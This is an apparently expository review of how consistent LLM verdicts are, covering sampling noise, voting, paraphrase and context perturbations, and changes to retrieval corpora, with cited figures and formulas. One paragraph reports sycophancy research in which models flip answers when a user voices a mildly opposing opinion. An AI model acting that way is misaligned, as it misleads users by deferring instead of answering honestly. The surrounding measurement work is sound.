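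Yagubyan attributes the variation at temperature zero to the hosted service. However, the runs were not exact repeats, because the protocol shuffled the order of the two responses. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 tasks. Some of the changes at temperature zero may therefore be reactions to the order. The two temperatures also had different numbers of runs, and on a close question the less common verdict tends to have a smaller share of ten runs than of 50. For an evenly split question, that share averages about 38% with ten runs and 44% with 50.

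### Why temperature zero is no guarantee

Bellibatlu and colleagues used exact repeats. They ran four models on their own computer and one, gpt-oss-20b, through the hosting company Groq:

| Model | Where it ran | Noise floor with sampling | Noise floor at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own computer | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Own computer | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Own computer | 2.5% | 0% |
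| Phi-3 Mini | Own computer | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Groq | 10.0% | 2.4% |

The batching and hardware effects described earlier can make a hosted model's scores vary even at temperature zero. Over the 400 calls at temperature zero, Groq's service returned 48 different system fingerprints, which identify the server's configuration.

Running a model on a private computer removes some of these causes but doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not explain the remaining variation in Phi-3 Mini. The DeepSeek-R1 model whose runs all agreed on only 76.2% of the news articles also ran locally at temperature zero. It writes out its reasoning first, so small differences can grow before it answers.

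Some services don't let users choose the temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, includes reasoning models that do not accept a temperature of zero. Its tables list these models' results under temperature zero, marked with an asterisk, although the models ran at their default setting. GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of the same task. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the 43 requirements.

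The software between the user and the model can also hide the temperature setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues reached Claude through Claude Code, a program for running AI agents, which did not expose the temperature even though Anthropic's own interface does. They advise measuring the floor at the settings the live system uses. A floor measured at temperature zero is a poor guide to the floor for a product that samples its answers.

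Decision models return probabilities directly, so they avoid sampling. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested five hosted decision models by twice sending each the same requests to compare two responses to each of 50 questions. Four models gave the same verdicts both times. The fifth, d1-ultra, changed two of the 47 verdicts that remained after three calls failed. A model that changed no verdicts across 50 pairs could still have a true change rate as high as about 6%.

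The probabilities were less stable than the verdicts. Only one of the five models, pplx-decider, returned identical probabilities each time a request was repeated. Jev's probability for the first response moved by up to 0.07 and d1-ultra's by up to 0.111. Shifts of that size matter most to programs that apply a strict threshold.

Subramanian also made sure that the second answers did not come from a cache of stored responses. If a service reuses a stored response, a test can show perfect agreement even though the model ran only once.

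### Consistent answers can be wrong

Small models can be much less consistent when they sample their answers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the results included:

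| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the news study, which used two options and temperature zero. They include only three larger models, so they are weak evidence that size alone produces consistency. In the news study, the small and large models from most companies were about equally consistent.

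Overall accuracy barely reflected this variation. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half the questions consistently. Its accuracy averaged 61.6% over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

Many of the consistent answers were wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, DeepSeek 7B was consistently right on 41% of the questions and consistently wrong on 33%. Mixtral, the most consistent model in the table, was consistently wrong on 29%. A tester who measured only repeatability would rank Mixtral above Llama 3.3 70B, which was more accurate.

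Repeated runs still provide some information about correctness when the model samples. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, fewer of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers stayed consistent, and the share of consistent answers that were correct rose from 73% to 86%. An operator could use consistency to select cases for human review, but even at temperature 1.0, 14% of the consistent answers would be wrong.

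### What voting can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy for random variation is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. If each call independently returns "yes" with probability p, the probability that at least three of five calls return "yes" is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

The last two columns below give the probability that two calls, or two separate votes of five calls, disagree.

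| Chance of "yes" per call | Chance that the vote is "yes" | Two single calls disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 48% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |

Voting therefore helps least on the borderline cases that cause most of the problems. A case with a 0.6 probability of "yes" on each call would need about 130 calls for the majority to be "yes" 99% of the time, and at exactly 0.5, adding calls doesn't make the majority any more stable.

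The measured gains follow this pattern. For the main model in the clinical study, voting over three runs reduced the floor from 8.7% to 6.3%, and voting over five reduced it to 5.3%, a 39% reduction with a wide confidence interval of 18% to 64%. Of the 21 patient-decision pairs that varied, 11 had a "yes" rate between 0.3 and 0.7, the range where adding runs to the vote lowers the floor slowly.

In Yagubyan's study, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs on average. Three runs were enough on the more stable tasks, but even 50 were too few on the 15 less stable ones. An operator can save money by starting with a few runs and adding more only when the answers differ.

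The formula assumes that the calls are independent. Five answers from a cache are copies of one answer and should count as one vote. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, all five calls return the same verdict, so voting costs five times as much as a single call and gives the same result.

Voting also cannot correct a shift that affects every call. Suppose a new wording lowers the chance of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1 on a case where "yes" is correct. Single calls under the old and new wordings disagree 82% of the time, while majority votes of five calls each disagree 98% of the time. Voting removes the random variation that sometimes hid the shift, so the wrong answer wins almost every vote under the new wording.

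## Experiments that alter the input but not its meaning

To measure how rewording affects a model's verdicts, a tester has to edit the input without changing the correct answer, then count the verdicts that flip. Preserving the correct answer is hard because many small edits change the question's meaning.

### Which changes should leave the answer alone

The table applies five kinds of perturbation to the shop's claim "Customers may return opened headphones within 30 days."

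| Perturbation | Example | The answer should stay the same if | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "retrun" for "return" | the intended word is still obvious | "3 days" for "30 days" |
| Paraphrase | "You have 30 days to send back headphones you have opened" | both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances | a version that leaves out "opened" |
| Layout | an extra blank line in the policy | the layout carries no information | losing the indentation that shows which products an exception covers |
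| Option order | "false or true" for "true or false" | each option means the same in any position | moving "none of the above" to the top |
| Irrelevant context | a page about gift wrapping before the policy | the added text contains no evidence about the claim | a page that sets a separate return period for audio products |

Rewording a search query is a different matter, because it can change which passages the model receives.

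Paraphrases are the hardest to get right. Alhetelah and Ahmad treat "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" as equivalent to asking whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours loans that only high earners repay could consistently answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. One of the two researchers checked all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them. Nobody else checked them, so it is unknown how often another reader would have objected.

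*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) applied a stricter filter. The researchers asked models which of two things to protect first, for example a dog or an unframed watercolour in steady rain. They discarded a paraphrase if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion, without considering the tested models' answers. Discarding paraphrases because they caused flips would make the measured flip rate too low.

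Retelling an input in a different tone can affect a model's decision even when the facts stay the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares such retellings with plain paraphrases across six model families. Value-laden retellings flipped decisions 21 percentage points more often than plain paraphrases, while more vivid retellings made no difference on average. A tester who mixed value-laden retellings with plain paraphrases would overestimate how sensitive the models are to wording alone.

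Much of the early concern was about layout. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) cites 2023 work by Sclar and colleagues showing that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76%. Salinas and Morstatter found in 2024 that even a space at the end of a prompt could change an answer. Both results come from older models, and the 76% is an extreme, so neither is a good estimate for a current system.

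### Paraphrased questions

The most consistent models that Alhetelah and Ahmad tested gave their majority answer about 90% of the time, so two paraphrases of the same question got different answers in roughly 13% to 20% of cases.

Llama 3 70B had a kappa about as low as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and the two models gave the same answer on 92.9% of prompts. This would be expected if both gave one answer, such as "Yes", to most of the questions. The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but none of their measures compares repeated runs of an identical question, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the wording.

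*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the value-laden phrases in descriptions of medical cases, at five levels of intensity, and kept the rest of each description fixed. Three frontier models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials on average at every level, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant. Departures rose sharply only when the researchers reversed the values in the case. This is encouraging evidence that the models responded to the content, but the results do not rule out that rewording increased departures by several percentage points.

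Flip rates from different studies are often not comparable because researchers count flips differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the answer. The flip rate therefore grows with the number of paraphrases, just as the share of cases with a split verdict grows with the number of repeated runs.

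*PSF-Med* also measured how often pairs of paraphrases got different answers on a subset of 500 questions. The two measures ranked the models in the same order, so either can be used to compare models on the same questions. The study excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses because its program could not extract a usable answer. A live system would still have to handle those responses.

Some experiments report only the overall share of correct answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed this share on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by at most 2.6 percentage points for any of eight models. GPT-4.1's share fell from 76.3% to 73.7%.

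A small change in a total can hide many flips. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports an example from a one-billion-parameter model. On a Spanish science test, switching to a scoring method based on paraphrases turned 126 wrong answers into right ones and 124 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. In English, 102 answers improved and 149 got worse, which lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. The experiment with the dog and the watercolour is therefore only weak evidence about single cases. Across 262 prompts, it found no reliable shift in how often four models chose each kind of option, but individual choices could have changed in both directions.

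### Irrelevant context

A paraphrase always leaves some doubt about whether the question stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving each question unchanged and putting meaningless text in front of it. They generated random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, removed English words, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, which contain no evidence for or against any answer.

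The researchers tested eight models on 1,690 questions from four benchmarks. The questions were multiple-choice in MMLU-Pro and GPQA and open-ended in Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with context, twice for each of the ten contexts. The temperature was 1, and the models reasoned as little as their settings allowed.

For question i, let s_i0 be the probability of a correct answer without context, and s_ij the probability with context j. The average change is

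Δ_i = (s_i1 + … + s_i10)/10 − s_i0.

Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes in two measures. Instability (INS) is the average of |Δ_i| over all questions, so improvements and losses both increase it. Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

Both measures would be above zero even if the context had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 trials on that question will differ by chance by an average of about 13 percentage points. Chance inflates WTD even more because WTD selects the questions with the largest apparent losses.

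The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate the size of the error. They drew random samples from each question's 20 answers without context, treated some as the baseline and others as if they came from the ten contexts, and calculated INS and WTD. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate the values that chance alone would produce, then subtracted the averages from the observed results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced INS from 4.6% to 2.4% and WTD from 20.6% to 10.0%, so about half of the apparent effect was noise.

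The table gives some of the corrected results, all in percent or percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
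| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 shows the main finding most clearly. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its chance of a correct answer on the worst tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. The highest INS, 13.6%, is a poor example of hidden instability because that model's accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, which a comparison of totals would have shown. The highest WTD, 53.2 points, is based on only 19 questions. A second estimate, which used separate trials to choose the worst questions and to measure their losses, was 61.7 points (95% confidence interval 40.0 to 74.8).

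GPT-5.5 was much more stable. Its accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, its INS was at most 4.9% and its WTD was at most 12.2 points. Its accuracy was also at or near the top on several of the tests. A model can have a low INS without being accurate. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly, so few correct answers could become wrong.

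The context affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Measurement noise cannot explain this. Between two halves of one model's MMLU-Pro trials, the changes had an average correlation of 0.73, and the researchers calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A list of fragile cases compiled with one model is therefore almost useless for another.

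Different kinds of irrelevant text had partly similar effects. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the changes caused by pseudo-words, random tokens, web pages and earlier questions and answers had an average correlation of 0.37. Ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect, but longer contexts affected different questions. The changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with a few irrelevant words is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will behave with a long irrelevant document.

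The effect shrank when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. Its INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 points. This is compatible with the finding that long reasoning makes answers more sensitive to rounding errors, because INS measures whether context changes the chance of a correct answer over many runs, and two single runs can disagree even when that chance stays the same.

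More training sometimes made models less stable. On the older MMLU benchmark, with shorter contexts, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate than the base version, but its WTD was also higher, at 40.7 points compared with the base version's 24.5.

These percentages are not flip rates, and most of the tasks were not binary. INS does not count switches from one wrong answer to another, which are possible only with more than two options. It also averages over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value, so a context that helps on a question can cancel one that hurts. On a binary task, the excess disagreement would be the square of the change in probability, as in the clinical bias test, so a loss of 53 points would add only 28 percentage points of disagreement. The experiment is a good reason to test binary systems with irrelevant text, but it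 does not predict how many verdicts will flip.

### Moral verdicts

Many real decisions depend on an account of events, and different people would describe the same events differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested the effect of these differences in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict.

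A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. Surface edits (removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence) flipped 7.5% of verdicts. None of these edits introduced typing errors, so the result is not direct evidence about their effect. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3%, while keeping the first person and removing the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%.

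Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits was largely within the noise floor, which they put at 8.3% on average. However, their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, while their flip rate compares one run with a majority. When three runs split two to one, only one departs from the majority, so a comparable noise figure would be between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. For GPT-4.1, the 7.3% flip rate exceeded even the uncorrected noise floor of 3.9%.

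The much larger effect of point of view is harder to interpret, because a reader may reasonably trust a narrator's account of their own quarrel less than a neutral report. The researchers also adapted the evaluation prompt to the form of each story, so the change in instructions may have caused some of the flips.

Some flips, such as from "no one" to "the other party", would not change a yes-or-no decision about whether the narrator was at fault. Across all the rewritten posts, including some with added persuasive remarks, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. A yes-or-no decision would therefore have flipped about 7% of the time.

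Changes to the instructions also had large effects. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5% on average, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that a judgment depends more on how a program asks for it than on how the story is told, but their samples do not support a direct comparison. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Changing the instructions would probably alter verdicts at a lower rate on the full set, but the rate should still worry a developer who moves instructions during a routine software update without retesting.

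### Which cases flip

If small margins cause flips, then how much a model's verdicts vary across repeated runs should help predict which cases will flip when the input changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by running 200 of the original posts 15 times each. They used 14 runs to measure how divided the verdicts were and the remaining run as the baseline for counting flips, so that one unusual run could not affect both measurements. The correlation between divided verdicts and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Their abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the analysis with separate runs is safer.

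When a model's verdicts on a post were almost unanimous across repeated runs, the predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25%. When the verdicts split about 65 to 35, the chance was 35% to 55%. Repeated runs can therefore identify posts with about twice the risk, but not a group of posts that is safe.

Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relationship. The correlation between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change was 0.66 in a raw estimate, but fell to 0.21 when they measured the two in separate trials. Uncertainty did not predict whether the context would help or hurt. Ambiguity ratings from three judge models predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change. A tester who selects cases that look ambiguous may therefore miss the ones that are fragile for a particular model.

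*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related result for inputs with added content, in this case a mildly worded opinion opposing the model's answer. The opinion's effect on the flip rate was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on questions it was certain about. But in the most affected models, the questions they were certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect. If the same holds for other changes, an operator who refers only borderline cases to a person will miss many flips.

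### Decision models across four prompts

Providers of decision models claim that their products are robust to changes in wording. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) tested three such models: Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and Strands Decider 2B, an open model with two billion parameters. It compared them with two ordinary language models, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B. Each system classified 12,633 social media texts in five languages as expressing joy, sadness, anger or fear.

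The researchers used four prompts, each with a different question and a different order of the options. Every emotion appeared once in each position, so a system that favored no position would choose each one 25% of the time. They scored the results with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each emotion, then averages the four scores. The table shows it on a scale from 0 to 100.

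| System | Average score | Standard deviation across prompts | Largest departure from 25% for any position (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 70.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 66.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.1 | 7.3 | 10.6 |

Four of the five systems had stable scores, including GPT-6 Luna, which is not a decision model. Qwen3.5-2B chose the first option in about a third of cases, and on one small dataset its scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 31 points.

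The decision format does not explain the difference. When Piccolo and colleagues read the probabilities of the four labels directly from Qwen3.5-2B, as they would with a decision model, the standard deviation stayed almost the same, at 7.4 points. Strands Decider 2B is built on the same base model, so its stability must come from its additional training.

The researchers ran all four prompts again on Jev and GPT-6 Luna to separate the effect of the prompt from random variation. For Jev, changing the prompt accounted for a standard deviation of 0.7 points and rerunning the same prompt for 0.4. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 0.8 and 0.9, so changing the prompt moved its score about as much as rerunning the same one.

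All these results concern the total score, which can stay nearly the same even when many labels change. Piccolo and colleagues do not report how many texts got a different label under a different prompt. When they ran each prompt twice, GPT-6 Luna gave the same label 95.4% of the time, so about 580 of the 12,633 labels changed per prompt, but its average score moved by only 0.3 points. Jev repeated 98.9% of its labels. These percentages compare runs of the same prompt, and the share of labels that change between different prompts could be higher.

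The paraphrased prompts also don't all pose the same question. One is about the emotion the message expresses, and another is about the emotional state of its writer. These have different answers when someone hiding their grief writes a cheerful message. Because the wording and the order of the options changed together, the results don't show which of them caused a difference. The researchers plan to release every system's label for every text, which would let anyone count the flips between prompts.

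## Changes in the retrieved documents

A checker that retrieves documents can reverse its verdict even when the claim, the instructions and the model stay the same, because part of every prompt comes from a collection that other people edit.

### From the collection to the verdict

Suppose the shop's program puts the five highest-ranked passages in the prompt, and the headphones policy ranks fourth. The shop then adds 200 product pages. Two of them mention headphones and returns often enough to outrank the policy, which drops to sixth place and out of the prompt. Without the policy in the prompt, m falls from 2 to −1 and the verdict becomes "false", although the policy is still in the collection and its text is unchanged.

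New pages can also alter the ranking without entering the top five. BM25, a widely used formula for keyword search, gives a word less weight the more documents contain it. Adding 200 pages about headphones lowers the weight of "headphones", and two old passages may swap places as a result. Rebuilding the index can also change which passages are retrieved, even if the documents stay the same. The software may cut pages into chunks at different points and separate a rule from its exception. Many vector databases also save time by searching approximately, so a rebuilt index can miss a passage that the old one found.

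Many additions to a document collection do not change what the system retrieves for a given question. If it retrieves the same passages in the same order, the prompt is identical, so a changed verdict must have another cause. An operator can check this by storing the retrieved text with each verdict.

### Justified and unjustified flips

When a decision flips between two snapshots of the corpus, the change is justified if the new snapshot contains evidence that settles the question differently, or that settles a question the old one left open. It is unjustified if the decisive evidence is the same in both.

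| Change in the shop's system | Verdict on "Customers may return opened headphones within 30 days" | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| The shop shortens the return period to 14 days | "true" to "false" | justified |
| The shop publishes its first policy on opened headphones, with a 30-day period | "false" to "true" | justified |
| The policy stays in the prompt, but a page about gift wrapping replaces one about delivery | "true" to "false" | unjustified |
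| New product pages push the unchanged policy out of the prompt | "true" to "false" | unjustified |

The two unjustified flips need different fixes. When the policy is no longer in the prompt, "false" is a reasonable answer given the evidence supplied, and the fault is in the search. When the policy is in the prompt both times, text unrelated to the claim has changed the model's answer.

An unjustified flip can still correct an error, for example when a better ranking brings the policy into the prompt for the first time. A test that counted every flip as a failure would give a perfect score to a checker that ignores new evidence.

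To tell which changed decisions are errors, someone has to find the passage that settles each claim, and sometimes there is more than one. For example, if a shop forgets to delete last year's policy, its documents may support both a 30-day limit and a 14-day limit. The correct decision then depends on which document takes precedence, which the shop has to settle before it can count errors.

### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

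Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how much answers change when only the document collection grows. They used an index of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, divided into seven shards. The system could search one shard in the first snapshot and all seven in the second. The model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), prompt and search method stayed the same. For each question, the model received up to 1,200 characters from each of the eight highest-ranked documents. It could also use its own knowledge or answer "UNKNOWN".

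Ning and Li measured the noise floor by collecting two answers per question from each snapshot. They also ran every search twice and got identical documents, so any difference between two answers to the same question from one snapshot came from the model or its server.

Let k(x, y) be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For one question, call the old snapshot's answers a₁ and a₂ and the new snapshot's answers b₁ and b₂. Agreement within the snapshots is

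w = [k(a₁, a₂) + k(b₁, b₂)] / 2

and agreement between them is

c = [k(a₁, b₁) + k(a₁, b₂) + k(a₂, b₁) + k(a₂, b₂)] / 4.

The average of w − c over all questions is the excess disagreement, or the disagreement between snapshots minus the noise floor. If both old answers are X and both new ones are Y, the score is 1. If only one of the four answers is Y, w and c are both 0.5 and the score is 0. If each snapshot gives one X and one Y, the score is −0.5. Negative scores have to stay in the average because they offset questions on which the snapshots differ by chance.

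The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, and Ning and Li fixed its analysis in advance. A language model judged whether answers meant the same thing, without being told which snapshot had produced them. Answers disagreed 21.125% of the time when they came from different snapshots and 10.875% of the time when they came from the same one, a difference of 10.25 percentage points. Without repeated runs on the same snapshot, a tester would have attributed about twice as much disagreement to the new documents. Under an exact-text comparison, answers from the same snapshot differed 74.75% of the time, and answers from different snapshots differed 6.4 percentage points more often.

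Accuracy, measured as exact matches with a reference answer, fell by only 1.5 points. In 800 comparisons between an old answer and a new one, the answer changed from a match to a non-match in 46 and from a non-match to a match in 34. In another 155, the two answers had different meanings but neither matched the reference, so the change did not affect measured accuracy. Not all of these answers were wrong, because a long answer that contains the reference can fail to match it exactly.

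On 40 of the 400 questions the answer flipped stably, meaning that the two old answers agreed with each other, the two new ones did too, and old and new differed. These questions contributed 10 of the 10.25 points. Two answers per snapshot are weak evidence of stability, because a question with two equally likely answers in both snapshots will look like a stable flip one time in eight. Given the measured noise floor, one would expect at most about 11 such chance flips among the 400 questions, so most of the 40 were probably real.

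Some of the changes were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the model answered "UNKNOWN" twice with one shard and gave the reference answer, Polly Walker, twice with seven. When asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it changed from the reference answer, the *Devastator*, to the *Executor*, a different ship. A question about the top three in the Grand National, a British horse race, didn't specify a year, and the answer changed from the 2013 race to the 2019 race. Ning and Li did not trace which document caused each change, so their 40 flips may include both justified and unjustified ones.

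They repeated the comparison on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then ran a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 100 of the original 400 questions:

| Test | Questions | Excess disagreement in meaning, in points (95% confidence interval) | Change in accuracy, in points | Stable flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4 Flash | 400 | 10.25 (7.2 to 13.4) | −1.5 | 40 |
| TriviaQA, V4 Flash | 200 | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.5) | +1.25 | 5 |
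| Natural Questions, V4 Pro | 100 | 8.75 (4.0 to 14.25) | +3.0 | 6 |

The excess was positive in all three tests, although accuracy fell in one and rose in two. On TriviaQA, the excess was only a fifth as large and barely distinguishable from zero. The V4 Pro result is close to V4 Flash's 9.25 points on the same 100 questions. Both models come from one company, and the second test also used a different interface, so it provides little evidence about models from other developers.

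The retrieved documents changed far more than the answers. On Natural Questions, the two lists of eight shared an average of 1.2 documents, and no question kept all eight. Yet 79% of the answers from different snapshots agreed in meaning. Questions that flipped stably had slightly less overlap than the rest (0.8 documents against 1.2), but the statistical tests were inconclusive. Overlap alone is therefore a poor way to predict which answers will change.

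Ning and Li also tested an intermediate snapshot with three shards. On 12 questions, the answer flipped stably between one and three shards and again between three and seven. On six of these, it returned to the original answer, so comparing only the first and last snapshots would have shown no change.

The judge was also a DeepSeek model. No human checked the labels, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the judge's work on 50 questions as a check. The two judges agreed on 95.7% of 1,400 comparisons. On that sample, the excess was 11.0 points with the new judge and 9.5 with the old one.

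Going from one shard to seven is a much larger change than a company's weekly update. The shards were always added in the same order, so the effect may depend on which documents were added. The retrieval was also not very useful, since V4 Flash scored 17.6% on Natural Questions without documents and 15.1% with seven shards. The audit is good evidence that changing the collection can alter answers while accuracy stays nearly flat, but it does not show how often answers would change in other systems. It also tested short text answers rather than true/false verdicts.

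### Excess disagreement for a yes-or-no answer

With only two possible answers, the excess is the square of the change in probability, as in the clinical bias test. To see why, suppose that the probability of "yes" on a case is p with the old snapshot and q with the new one. One run from each snapshot will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs from the old snapshot disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). The noise floor is the average of these, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it leaves

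p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

If the new documents lower the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, runs from different snapshots disagree 42% of the time. The noise floor, which is the average disagreement between runs from the same snapshot, is 33%. The excess is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 change in probability.

Very different changes can produce the same excess. An excess of 10.25 points could mean that about one case in ten reversed completely, or that the probability moved by 0.32 on every case. Stable flips help distinguish the two, and in the Natural Questions test they suggested that a small group of questions had changed completely. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, p and q can only be 0 or 1, and the excess equals the flip rate.

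Ning and Li's figures could be too high or too low for a true/false checker. On 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched the reference, so a checker judging whether the reference answer was correct might have answered "false" with both snapshots. But the verdict on a claim near the threshold can flip even when a free-text answer would have kept its meaning.

### True/false verdicts with two rankings

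In *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (Du, 2026), four small open models decided whether evidence supported or refuted claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and RAGuard. In one condition, BM25 selected the passages. In the other, BGE, a reranker model that re-sorts search results by meaning, selected them from the same pool. Each model usually received three passages.

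Du designed the study to test whether the measured benefit of BGE depends on an arbitrary answer format. The eight formats differed in their labels (A and B or X and Y), which letter meant "supports", and which option came first. Before running the models, Du decided that the benefit would have to vary across formats by more than 1.5 percentage points to matter.

In the main test, none of the six combinations of model and dataset showed variation clearly above this limit, and in none did the format clearly reverse which ranking was better. This null result is useful because an earlier result had suggested that the format mattered, and it is more credible because the test was planned in advance. It does not show that formats are interchangeable, because five of the six combinations were too uncertain to meet Du's condition for equivalence. For Qwen2.5-3B on FEVER, the estimated variation was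 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.7, so the true effect could be almost zero or well above the limit.

Du's published averages imply a minimum share of verdicts that changed between BM25 and BGE, though Du does not count the changes directly. With BGE's passages, Qwen's accuracy on FEVER rose by about 13.2 points on supported claims and fell by 5.2 points on refuted ones, because the model answered "supports" more often in both groups. The groups were equally large, so at least 9.2% of the verdicts flipped, while overall accuracy rose by 4.0 points. The same calculation gives minimums of 2.5% to 4.1% for the other three models. The true rates may be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel within each group. Sampling can't explain the flips, since Du compared the probabilities of the two labels instead of drawing an answer.

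All these flips were unjustified in the sense defined above, because the claims and the pool of documents stayed the same. With Qwen, however, more of the flips corrected an error than caused one. The flips also show why an operator should look at yes and no answers separately, because a content filter could become four points more accurate and still let through more of the material it was supposed to stop.

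### The same passages in a different order

A new ranking can change the order of the passages without replacing any of them. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five passages, one of which contained the answer, and tried to cause errors by rearranging them. With the answer passage fixed in first place, they succeeded on 50.8% of 1,000 questions. The success rate rose to 71.4% with that passage in second place and 85.5% with it in fourth. The five passages totaled fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the length of the text does not explain the errors.

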